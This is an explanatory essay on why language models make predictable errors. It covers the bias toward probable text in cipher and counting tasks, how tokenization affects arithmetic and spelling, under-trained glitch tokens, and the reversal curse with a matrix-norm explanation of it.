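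### Why a next-word predictor should lean toward probable text

Language models suit rational analysis better than people do because the training program specifies their goal, and their environment is largely a collection of text whose statistics researchers can measure. Anderson had to use library statistics as a substitute because it was impractical to follow people around and record which memories they needed.

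In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to predict language models' failures from their training task alone, which is next-word prediction, or "autoregression". They named their method the teleological approach, from the Greek for "goal", and compare language models to human backs. Our spines evolved for walking on four legs, so we get back pain that would be hard to explain from how we walk now. Similarly, a model trained to continue Internet text may make odd mistakes when people use it to sort a list.

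Their argument uses Bayes' rule. A model looks for the most probable output given its input, and

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well a candidate output fits the input. The second, the prior, is how probable the output is as a piece of text. If a task has exactly one correct answer, the likelihood is zero for every other output and the prior should make no difference. In practice, the model's estimate of the likelihood will be slightly wrong, so several candidates get a nonzero likelihood and the prior helps determine which one the model produces.

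One of their tests asked models to decode the sentence "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." It was in rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. "Chanted" becomes "punagrq", and "changed" would have become "punatrq". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "changed" is 99 times as probable as "chanted" in this sentence. Suppose also that the model gives the code it sees a likelihood of 0.90 if the word was "chanted" and 0.05 if it was "changed". Then:

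chanted: 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.0090

changed: 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495

The model now gives "changed" a probability of about 85%, even though it read the code fairly well. If the original word had been "changed", the model would have given it a probability of more than 99.9%, even reading the code just as imprecisely. If the model read the code more accurately, with a likelihood of 0.001 for the wrong word, it would give "chanted" a probability of about 90%. The model errs when the prior favours the wrong word more strongly than the likelihood favours the right one. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, actually wrote "changed".

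McCoy and colleagues derived three predictors of accuracy from this argument:

- **The probability of the correct output.** This should matter whenever the model is uncertain, which is most of the time.
- **The probability of the task.** A model that has seen few examples of a task will have blurrier likelihoods, so it should do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty.
- **The probability of the input.** This should matter less, because networks usually cope with new inputs that resemble old ones. It should matter a lot only when the model must have met that particular input before, as when it gives a named person's birthday.

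### Ciphers and counting

The researchers tested five models on eleven tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, all now several generations old. The researchers asked for answers without prompting for a chain of thought. They wanted to show only that a model performs worse on some versions of a task than on others, not that it can't do the task.

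For the cipher test, they took sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less probable versions by replacing some words with unlikely but grammatical ones. They then shuffled most of the words in those versions to make the least probable ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The second and third sets contain the same words, so unusual vocabulary can't explain a difference between them. Each condition had 100 sentences.

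GPT-4's accuracy on this and some of the other tasks was as follows:

| What varied | Task | More probable version | Less probable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Input | Encode in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |
| Task | Translate into a common or a rare variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

Input probability had little or no effect on most tasks but a large effect on the birthday task, as predicted. The wrong answers also fitted the argument. When the researchers replaced one word of an ordinary sentence with an improbable word, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the original sentence more often than the correct, altered one.

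McCoy and colleagues varied the task by testing all 25 possible shifts of the alphabet. The most common shifts in a large sample of web text are 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the obvious example, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on Internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with these three shifts and fewer than 3% with any other. Claude 3 could decode some of the rare shifts, but it also did best around 13. The difficulty of the procedure does not easily explain this pattern. Someone who decoded by stepping through the alphabet in the shorter direction would find 13 the hardest shift, because it takes the most steps.

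Counting gives a similar contrast. The models counted the words in lists of 1 to 100 words, with 30 lists of each length. Accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, which are common numbers in text. For GPT-4, accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the number appears in text and 0.70 with its size, in absolute value. For Claude 3, the figures were 0.85 and 0.66, while Llama 3 was an exception. The correlations alone are modest evidence, since small numbers are also common ones. The jumps are more convincing, because a counter that gradually lost track should become steadily less accurate as the lists got longer, rather than do better on 30 words than on 29.

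These results fit poorly with a simple reading of Simon's argument. On that reading, GPT-4's inner limits should have shown when it tried to decode a rot-10 message, because the task was far beyond its ability. In one such case, the correct answer was a sentence about a university professor, but GPT-4 produced "To be or not to be". The error reflects the popularity of Hamlet. Under the Bayesian argument, when the likelihood gives no guidance, the answer should come from the prior, in which famous quotations are very probable.

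An inner limit is still involved, because something made the likelihood blurry. McCoy and colleagues assume this blur rather than derive it. Their argument predicts that GPT-4 will do better on probable sentences than on improbable ones, but it would fit scores of 99% and 95% as well as the actual 51% and 13%. The amount of blur is a side condition in Simon's sense, and the researchers had to measure it by experiment.

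### Do reasoning models still do this?

McCoy and colleagues found that a chain of thought made GPT-4 much better at ciphers, but that the model remained sensitive to the probability of the output and the task, so having to answer at once may not fully explain these models' failures. OpenAI then released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning (adjusting the model to earn rewards, here for solving problems) to write a chain of thought before answering.

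In a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of o1 some of the same tasks. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It also wrote longer chains of thought for improbable answers on all four tasks where they varied output probability.

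Task probability mattered much less than before. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions. The researchers suspected that the tests had become too easy to show a difference, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. With ciphers, it handled shifts of 12 and 13 equally well if the message was a probable sentence, but did worse on 12 than on 13 if it was an improbable one. This combination follows from the Bayesian argument, because a less precise likelihood does little damage when the prior already favours the right answer.

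A model can also use very different numbers of tokens on two tasks where its accuracy is nearly the same. o1 scored 100% when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when it used the second letters, but it needed far more tokens for the second letters. Three of the five pairs of tasks showed almost no difference in tokens, so token use doesn't always detect rarity either.

More recent models make even fewer errors on simple tasks. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test with six models. They were right 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with a high level of reasoning, and two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. The test didn't vary the probability of the correct answer, so it neither confirms nor refutes the prediction. Its results suggest that a fair test of the prediction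 on current models would need harder problems or a count of the tokens they use.

Another way to get errors from a capable model is to damage it. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) reports preregistered tests (the researchers fixed their predictions and thresholds beforehand) on models damaged in seven ways. On a set of science questions, the more frequent an answer was, the more likely the model was to keep getting it right, with a median association of 0.38. When the answer was in the prompt, the association was only 0.08. The Bayesian argument implies roughly this pattern, since a model needs a prior less when the prompt contains the answer. But training may also store frequent facts more robustly, which would give the same result without any bias toward probable text.

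Reinforcement learning makes failures harder to predict from the training task. McCoy and colleagues note that a full analysis has to consider every kind of optimisation that shaped a system. Outsiders can therefore predict less when they know little about a model's later training. OpenAI hadn't published the details of o1's training, so McCoy and colleagues had to assume that next-word prediction was still a large part of it.

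### Coarse and fine descriptions of the task

Even for a model with no later training, the predictions depend on whether the task is described coarsely, as "model the distribution of text", or finely, as "predict the next token, left to right, under this tokenizer".

The coarse description says nothing about direction. For any two words a and b in a row, the rules of probability give

P(a, b) = P(a) × P(b | a) = P(b) × P(a | b)

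where P(a) is the chance that a comes first and P(b) the chance that b comes second. If "so" has a probability of 0.01 and "long" follows it 2% of the time, the pair has a probability of 0.0002. If "long" has a probability of 0.001 in second place and "so" comes before it 20% of the time, the answer is again 0.0002. The same holds for longer texts, so a perfect model of text could work in either direction, and could also use letters instead of tokens. Nothing in the coarse description favours one of these over another.

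An engineer chooses whether to train a network to predict text forwards or backwards, fill in gaps or read raw bytes. The fine description of the task records these design choices, so predicting an error from "left to right, under this tokenizer" already uses part of the system's design. Lieder and Griffiths similarly count the mind's own resources as part of the environment to which its methods adapt, as Simon did with the contents of long-term memory.

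A description of the task can include too much. If it also included the number of layers, the numerical precision and eventually the weights, "the task" would predict every error the network makes without explaining any of them. The description needs to be settled before anyone looks at the errors.

By this standard, the title *Embers of Autoregression* is a little misleading. McCoy and colleagues say that sensitivity to the probability of word sequences would probably arise in any system that models text, and that sensitivity to task probability would probably arise in any system that learns statistically. Neither effect depends on predicting text from left to right, so both follow from the coarse description.

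### What counts as a prediction from the task

A failure is predicted from the task if someone could derive both its direction and its pattern before looking at the network. They may use a stated description of the task, coarse or fine, and statistics of the training text, and may assume that the system learned the task well but imperfectly. They may not use any record of the network's mistakes, or the network's architecture except where the fine description already includes it.

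The direction is which of two conditions will be worse. The pattern is how errors change as some quantity varies, and what the wrong answers look like. "Language models will make mistakes with ciphers" includes neither, while "Accuracy will peak at shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and the errors will be common phrases" includes both. Someone with a large sample of web text could have predicted the latter without ever using a language model. The definition doesn't require the size of the effect, because that depends on side conditions.

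Predictions that researchers wrote down before seeing a model's errors deserve more trust than explanations they derived afterward. It is easy to find a reason for an error once we know about it, and a derivation with several free choices can be adjusted to reach the known answer. Predictions also deserve more trust if they rule something out. For example, the frequency of ciphers in web text would have been the wrong explanation if GPT-4 had decoded every shift equally badly, or had got steadily worse from 1 to 13.

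## Do spelling and arithmetic errors come from how text is cut into tokens?

Language models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", and older ones also made odd mistakes when adding large numbers. People usually blame the tokenizer, because it gives a model tokens instead of individual letters or digits. If they are right, both errors should be predictable from how the tokenizer splits text. The evidence for this is much stronger for the addition errors than for the miscounted letters.

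### How a tokenizer gets its pieces

Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted from data compression in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). The method starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols within words, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats the counting and merging a chosen number of times.

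Suppose the text consists of "raw" six times, "straw" four times, "stay" three times, and "law" and "berry" twice each. Leaving out a marker that the original method puts at the end of each word, the first four merges are:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + w | 12 | aw |
| 2 | r + aw | 10 | raw |
| 3 | s + t | 7 | st |
| 4 | st + raw | 4 | straw |

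The vocabulary now has thirteen entries: the nine original letters and four merged symbols. To tokenize a new word, the program splits it into letters and applies the merges in the same order. "Strawberry" becomes straw|b|e|r|r|y. In a larger text, "berry" would soon become a single symbol too, and the word would need only two tokens. Real tokenizers usually start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and many have vocabularies of more than 100,000 entries.

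Merges depend on frequency, so a tokenizer can split words and numbers in places that make little sense to a reader. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) points out that GPT-3's tokenizer had a single token for some three-digit numbers but not for others.

### The letters are hidden but not lost

A model that receives "straw" and "berry" gets two numbers, and neither contains an r. But it could still work out the answer. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, gives a short proof that letter counts add up over tokens. Writing #r for the number of r's:

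#r(strawberry) = #r(straw) + #r(berry) = 1 + 2 = 3

Because the vocabulary is finite, a table with the letter counts of every token would be enough to count the letters in any word. Llama 3's tokenizer has 128,256 entries, so a table for the 26 letters would hold about 3.3 million small numbers, while even a fairly small model has billions of weights. Finding a letter's position takes slightly more information, namely the length of each token and the positions of the letters inside it. The "e" in "strawberry" comes after the five letters of "straw" and the "b" of "berry", so it is the seventh letter.

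The tokenizer therefore doesn't impose an architectural limit on counting letters in ordinary words. A model that miscounts either hasn't learned the table accurately or doesn't use it properly.

Models do learn something about the letters in their tokens. In *SUBTOKENTEST*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, represents how many times each letter occurs in a string. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal numbers. These probes did much better than probes trained on shuffled labels, and most of the improvement came within the first two or three layers. The probes did best on normal words, worse on misspelled ones, and worst on random letters.

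### Adding numbers in groups of three

The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every number of one, two or three digits, and cuts longer numbers into threes from the left. This is awkward for addition. Here is the same sum with the digits grouped from the left and from the right:

456|7 + 678|9 = 113|56

4|567 + 6|789 = 11|356

In the first version, "456" and "678" represent tens, but "113" represents hundreds. Adding the first tokens gives 1,134, so the model has to shift the result by one digit before it can write "113". It also has to determine the length of the answer before it writes anything. In the second version, matching tokens have the same place value, so the sum works like ordinary column addition with larger columns. The right-hand tokens add up to 1,356, which leaves 356 and a carry of 1, and the left-hand tokens then give 4 + 6 + 1 = 11.

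Singh and Strouse compared the two groupings on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They couldn't send tokens to the models directly, so they forced the grouping from the right by adding commas, as in 8,302,080. The numbers had seven to nine digits, and each prompt included eight solved examples.

| Grouping | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| From the left (the default) | 75.6% | 84.4% |
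| From the right (with commas) | 97.8% | 98.9% |

Commas might instead help because people often write large numbers with them, so the training text may contain more sums in that format, or because the extra tokens give the model more computation. Singh and Strouse tested both possibilities on GPT-3.5. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash marks worked about as well as commas when they grouped the digits from the right. Separators that kept the grouping from the left didn't help and often made the results worse. Extra spaces around the plus and equals signs didn't help either.

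The pattern of errors also fits this explanation, and a general weakness at arithmetic would not produce it. When the answer had the same number of digits as one of the numbers being added, GPT-3.5 did about equally well with either grouping. When the answer was longer than both, so that its tokens didn't line up with theirs, accuracy with the default grouping fell to 8.25%. In almost all the wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth, which begins the second token, was wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference, although carrying is what makes such sums hard for people.

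These results come from older models, and the effect varied among them. It was weaker in GPT-4's June 2023 version and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo. Developers can avoid the misalignment by giving every digit its own token, as they did for PaLM, Mistral and the first two generations of Llama. The gap is therefore fixable if we treat the tokenizer as something developers can change.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, ran a cleaner test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because the model is open, they could change how digits were grouped into tokens without adding commas, so the network and the text stayed the same. Grouping the digits from the right raised accuracy on addition and subtraction with ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

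Boman suggests measuring such effects by the drop in errors when researchers change one stage of the process and run the rest as before:

Δ = error rate with the usual tokens − error rate with the changed tokens

For these sums, Δ is 63.5 − 29.8 = 33.7 percentage points. Boman adds that a positive Δ doesn't mean the changed stage is the only cause, and Llama still got about three in ten sums wrong with the better grouping.

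### What happens when the model gets single letters?

Zheng and colleagues did the same with spelling. They asked Llama to count the most common letter in strings of five to ten characters, first with each string as its usual single token and then with one token per letter. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5%, a Δ of only 7 points. About four-fifths of the errors remained, though almost all of them should have disappeared if hidden letters were the whole problem.

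That comparison probably understates the tokenizer's share, because Llama had hardly any practice with text in single-letter tokens. Across twenty standard benchmarks, it kept only 79.4% of its usual performance in this format. Even on CUTE, a benchmark about the characters in words, its score fell from 68.0 to 52.7. Models that had only been pretrained had more trouble. One replied to a request for a recipe with "I aam glade tio hear", as if the prompt had been full of typing errors. Single letters make spelling easier to see but the rest of the prompt harder to process, and the 7 points are the net result of both effects. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) makes the same type of comparison in other languages.

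Another approach is to keep the tokenization unchanged and examine which questions models get wrong. In *CHARBENCH*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) gave seven models questions about words and other strings of four to ten characters, and let them write only a final number. The newest model dated from late 2024. The table gives the average correlation between a correct answer and each of several properties of the question. A negative correlation means models did worse as the property increased.

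| Property | Counting a letter | Finding its first occurrence | Finding its last occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens in the word | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Length of the word | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Size of the correct answer | −0.31 | −0.31 | +0.07 |
| Length of the token that contains the letter | – | −0.23 | −0.15 |

How often the letter occurred mattered most for counting. The number of tokens hardly mattered, but it is a crude measure of how well tokenization hides the letters, since a long word in two tokens may hide more than a short word in one. The average number of letters per token is a better measure, and its correlation was still only −0.14. "Strawberry" seems to be hard more because it has three r's than because it is split into two or three tokens.

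The models also tended to count too low. A bias towards probable answers, like the one McCoy and colleagues found with ciphers, might explain this. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model that guesses "one" when unsure will usually be right, but it will undercount repeated letters.

Models found letter positions less accurately than they counted letters. They averaged 77.3% on counting a letter, but 43.6% on finding its first occurrence and 32.4% on finding its last. In GPT-4o, the best of the seven, accuracy correlated more strongly with the length of the token containing the letter than with any other property, at about −0.25 for both position tasks. We would expect this if the model encodes roughly which letters are in a token but encodes their order less accurately. The evidence is modest, though, because token length wasn't the strongest factor on average across the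 seven models, and long tokens are more common in long words, which are harder anyway.

### Counting the items in a list

Some researchers also blame tokenization when models miscount the words in a list. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on seven open models from 2024 and 2025. They used 1,300 lists of three to fifteen items, some made of common English words and others of random letters and digits. The random items had about four times as many tokens each as the common words, so they should have been harder to count if splitting items into more tokens confused the models.

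All seven models did better on the random strings, by 7 to 24 percentage points. Qwen2.5-32B went from 70% to 92%. Extra tokens therefore can't be the main reason that models miscounted the ordinary lists. They may still do some harm, since random strings are also easier to tell apart than common words, which may have helped the models.

The wrong answers suggest that the failure happens later in processing. In one set of lists, Qwen2.5-32B was always right about ten items but right only 5% of the time about eleven, because it tends to answer odd lengths with a nearby even number. Its accuracy doesn't simply decline as the list gets longer. Ait Hou and colleagues also trained a probe to read the number of items from the last layer. When a model answered incorrectly, the probe still recovered the true number in 85–96% of cases, compared with about 7% when they scrambled the labels. The model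 had apparently encoded the count but failed to turn it into the right answer. Spaces separated the items, though, so tokenization never hid them the way it hides letters. These results are evidence against blaming the number of tokens, but they don't settle what causes spelling mistakes.

### Tokens that the model has hardly seen

Some failures do depend on particular tokens. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) described strings that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 respond bizarrely, sometimes with insults. Each of these strings, which researchers call glitch tokens, was a single token in the models' vocabulary. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was a Reddit user's name. A later post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III: Glitch token archaeology*, traced others, such as "quickShipAvailable", to the code of online shops.

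*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains how under-trained tokens arise. Developers usually build the tokenizer on a smaller collection of text than the one they use to train the network. A user name that is frequent in the first collection gets its own token, but if it hardly appears in the second, the network gets almost no training on that token. In many models, training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token occurs, apart from a general shrinking of the weights. The embedding of an unused token therefore stays near its starting value or drifts towards zero. Byte-pair encoding adds to the problem because it keeps the intermediate pieces of long merges. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary includes "TheNitrome", a fragment of the user name "TheNitromeFan".

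Land and Bartolo used the embeddings to pick the 2% of each vocabulary that looked most likely to be under-trained. They then prompted the model to repeat each of these tokens, and counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. By this test, under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary.

Land and Bartolo also compared models that share a tokenizer but not their training text. GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same text as its tokenizer, and they confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in it. OLMo 7B, which uses essentially the same tokenizer but different training text, had 178. Most of these tokens become a problem only when the model and its tokenizer are trained on different text, so neither the tokenizer nor the architecture alone explains the difference.

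We can learn little from glitch tokens about what a network can do at its limits, even though the errors they cause look like dramatic failures under stress. The network may fail at a task as easy as repeating a word, because training never adapted it to that token.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, counting a token as a glitch if the model can't repeat it, spell it or give its length. By this definition, 11.86% of the tokens in the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, a current open model, are glitches when the model answers without written reasoning. Many of these must be ordinary pieces of words that the model has seen often but can't spell, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Land and Bartolo's 0.1–1%. The paper also cites online posts about glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but it tests only open models.

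In one of their examples, the model described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts, but correctly described it as a library of icons when they wrote "fort awesome" with a space. They then looked for ways to feed a model the same text in different tokens. Undoing the last merge of every glitch token repaired 37% of them in Llama-3.1-8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it broke so many normal tokens that the total number of failures rose. For example, removing the merge that makes "rastructure" also prevented the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure". Choosing a separate replacement for each glitch token repaired 85% of them on average across ten models. The networks had not changed, so these failures depend on the choice of tokens.

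### Replacing a word with itself

Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, found a different failure connected with token boundaries. They put brackets around some words in news articles and asked open models to replace only those words. Across more than 11,000 attempts, the models sometimes replaced a word with different tokens that spelled the same word. For example, "unbelievable" was one token in the input but became "un", "bel" and "ievable" in the output. Larger models also made this error.

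Ayoobi and colleagues think the model "believes" it has made the change, because the tokens are different, but there is another possible explanation. Tokenizers often have separate entries for a word with and without a space before it. A word directly after a bracket has no space before it, so the token could change if a model copied the word and dropped the brackets, without trying to replace the word. Copying alone would not explain why "unbelievable" came out in three tokens, but the models also chose their tokens with some randomness, and a random choice of "un" could lead to the rest of the word. Under either explanation, someone who saw only the text would find an unchanged word and miss the role of tokenization.

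### Models that read bytes

We could test the tokenizer's role more directly with a model that reads raw bytes, because it receives each letter of an English word separately. If such a model made the same spelling mistakes as other models, the tokenizer would be a poor explanation for them. Hou and colleagues say that some recent models that group bytes into patches of varying size, instead of using a fixed vocabulary, still struggle with tasks about characters. That suggests access to the letters isn't enough. But Hou and colleagues didn't test any of these models, which could struggle and still do much better than models with a fixed vocabulary, so we can't tell how much of the problem the tokenizer causes.

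A fair comparison would also be hard to make. Singh and Strouse say that the ideal experiment would train the same architecture on the same text with different ways of cutting up numbers. But if one tokenizer uses fewer tokens for the same text, its model trains on more text when both models get the same number of tokens, and the other model uses more computation when both get the same text. The difference would be even larger with bytes. Reading bytes is also slower, which Land and Bartolo give as a reason most developers still use tokenizers.

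### Spelling with written steps

A model can count a word's letters without a new tokenizer if it first writes them out, as in "s, t, r, a, w", and then reads them back as separate tokens. Singh and Strouse saw a similar effect with sums. When the examples in the prompt showed GPT-3.5 how to rewrite a problem with commas before solving it, the model did nearly as well as when the problem already had commas. It could regroup the digits, but didn't do so within a single forward pass.

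Hou and colleagues tested several models on practical tasks that depend on individual characters. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 write long chains of thought before they answer, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 don't. Some of the results were:

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a text into a record of keystrokes | 86% | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Rebuild a text from its keystrokes | 0% | 94% | 0% | 100% |
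| Find diagonal lines on a Gomoku board | 30% | 81% | 34% | 94% |
| Encode or decode a cipher without error | 30% | 43% | 25% | 40% |

In the first two rows, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 could usually break a text into characters, but they could never work out the final text from a series of keystrokes and deletions. That task requires keeping track of a changing text as well as knowing how words are spelled, which suggests that spelling isn't the only difficulty.

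GPT-5 is much newer than GPT-4, so written steps may not account for all of its advantage. A better comparison is between two settings of the same model, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, which found 42% of the diagonal lines with low reasoning effort and 97% with high effort. The 2026 letter-counting test mentioned earlier shows the same effect. But two Claude models in that test made no mistakes even without reasoning, so some recent models can count letters in easy cases without writing them out.

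Writing out steps uses many tokens and doesn't always help. On the keystroke tasks, DeepSeek-R1 used about 2,100 tokens, compared with 21 for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 wrote about 10,000 tokens on the cipher tasks and still got only 40% exactly right, although its answers were usually close. A small reasoning model with 7 billion weights improved on a task with DNA and protein sequences as its reasoning limit rose to about 2,000 tokens, but became less accurate when Hou and colleagues made it reason for longer.

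## Why can a model learn that A is B and not know that B is A?

The tokenizer hides spelling from a model, but a model can also fail to use a fact that it has clearly learned. In what is called the reversal curse, a model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" may answer questions about Daphne Barrington correctly but be unable to name the director of "A Journey Through Time". This suits Simon's argument because the reverse question distinguishes a model that stores a two-way link between A and B from one that stores only a route from A to B. The two models would agree on every question that starts with A.

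### Facts trained in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave GPT-3 extra training on facts about invented people, which it couldn't have seen before. Thirty of the facts always put the name first, and another 30 put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. A third set presented other facts in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such sentences are reversible.

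The largest GPT-3 model answered new questions about the first two sets with these accuracies:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model that scores zero may still have partial knowledge, so the researchers also compared the probability it gave the correct name with the probability it gave a random name from the training set. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no significant difference in any of the twelve comparisons. As far as these tests could detect, the models had not formed even a weak association in the reverse direction. Changing the training settings, switching to a Llama model and using about ten times as much data didn't help.

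Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. When asked about 1,000 celebrities, it could name a parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. When asked to name a child of each of these parents, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

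This is weaker evidence than the results with invented facts, because the researchers didn't know what text GPT-4 had been trained on. OpenAI may also have trained it to avoid revealing personal information, though Llama models without such training showed the same gap. The 33% is now only of historical interest, and the Tom Cruise example is no longer a good test, because it is so well known that newer models have probably been trained on it in both orders.

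### In the prompt and in the weights

GPT-3 could reverse the same facts when they were in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave it a sentence in one order, along with three solved examples, and asked for the reverse. Three of the four model sizes scored 100% in both directions, and the smallest scored 100% in one and 96.7% in the other. GPT-3 can therefore make the inference, but it lacks access to the fact when the fact is stored only in its weights.

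Putting the fact in the prompt before the question makes such a difference because attention lets the position that produces the answer draw on both names, whichever came first. If the fact is only in the weights, the model has to recall "Daphne Barrington" from "A Journey Through Time" alone. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" may add information about B to the model's representation of A, but that nothing rewards adding information about A to its representation of B.

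People often state a fact in both orders, sometimes in the same document, so a collection of text that contains "A is B" is more likely to contain "B is A" too. A very good model of text would therefore raise the probability of the reverse sentence after learning the original. GPT-3 did not, so the goal of predicting text does not by itself explain the failure.

### Is the problem the order or the meaning?

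"B is A" is shorthand, and it doesn't always follow from "A is B". "Alice is a doctor" doesn't imply that any doctor is Alice. Reversing "Alice's husband is Bob" requires a different relation, as in "Bob's wife is Alice". A parent may also have several children, which is partly why the researchers asked GPT-4 for each child ten times. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that simply swapping A and B can test for an inappropriate reversal instead of a valid one. We should count a missing reverse answer as a failure only if that answer follows from the original fact.

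Perhaps, then, models fail because they don't understand that "son" is the inverse of "father". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested this by training small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented families. Suppose the text includes "A is the father of B" but never states the inverse. They could then ask two types of question:

- "Who is the son of A?" has the answer B. It uses a new relation but keeps the order of the names.
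- "Who is the father of B?" has the answer A. It keeps the relation but reverses the names.

With suitable training, the models correctly answered more than 95% of the questions with a new relation, but did far worse when the names were reversed. The gap was similar for symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse to understand. It almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders. A missing concept of inversion therefore can't explain the failure in these models. However, the invented text used only a few sentence patterns, and the researchers did not also compare forward and reverse questions on a model pretrained on ordinary text.

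### One matrix in four blocks

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, show how the failure arises in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. It has one attention layer. Its input is a name and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", and its output is a score for each possible answer. The trained weights combine into a matrix W, in which the entry W(y, x) is the support that input x gives to output y. The model gives both inputs equal attention, so

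score(y) = ½ W(y, name) + ½ W(y, relation)

Suppose Alice is married to Bob, and Carol to Dan. Apart from the columns for relations, W has four blocks:

| | Input is a wife's name | Input is a husband's name |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is a wife's name** | wife → wife | husband → wife |
| **Output is a husband's name** | wife → husband | husband → husband |

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Carol's husband is Dan" fills the lower left block, so Alice supports Bob more than Dan, and Carol supports Dan more than Bob. "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on the upper right block, where Bob supports Alice and Carol equally. The relation "wife" can't break the tie because it raises every wife's score by the same amount, so the model can only guess, even though it has learned who each woman's husband is.

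*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proved that a one-layer model fails to learn the reverse fact because training increases the weight from A to B but not the weight from B to A. The reverse answer therefore never becomes more likely than a random guess. In Ma and colleagues' later model, Bob also never appears as an input during training, but W is the product of two other matrices, so an update for another name can still change Bob's entries. Many versions of W fit the forward facts, and some of them also contain the reverse facts. The result depends on which version gradient descent (the method that adjusts the weights step by step) reaches.

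### How "A is A" changes the solution

A theorem used by Ma and colleagues implies that gradient descent tends towards the W with the smallest nuclear norm, among those that give every correct training answer a lead of at least 1 after rescaling. The nuclear norm measures the size of a matrix, and is low when a few patterns account for most of it. A single couple is enough to see the effect. Let f be the support that Alice gives to Alice, l the support that Alice gives to Bob, m the support that Bob gives to Bob, and g the support that Bob gives to Alice. The nuclear norm of these four numbers is

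√(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|)

The forward fact requires l to be at least 1. The smallest-norm solution sets l to 1 and the other three entries to 0, for a norm of 1. Setting g, the reverse entry, to 1 as well would raise the norm to 2, so gradient descent leaves it at 0.

Now add the statements "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". They contain no information about who is married to whom, but they require f and m to be at least 1. With f = l = m = 1, there are two cases to compare:

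g = 0: √(1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 2) = √5 ≈ 2.24

g = 1: √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 2

Filling in the reverse entry now gives a lower penalty than leaving it empty. All four numbers are equal, so Alice and Bob form a single pattern that either name can activate. The calculation leaves out the parts of W that treat all wives alike and all husbands alike, and these parts determine which of the two names the model gives. Ma and colleagues prove that, with two or more couples, the correct wife then scores higher than every other name.

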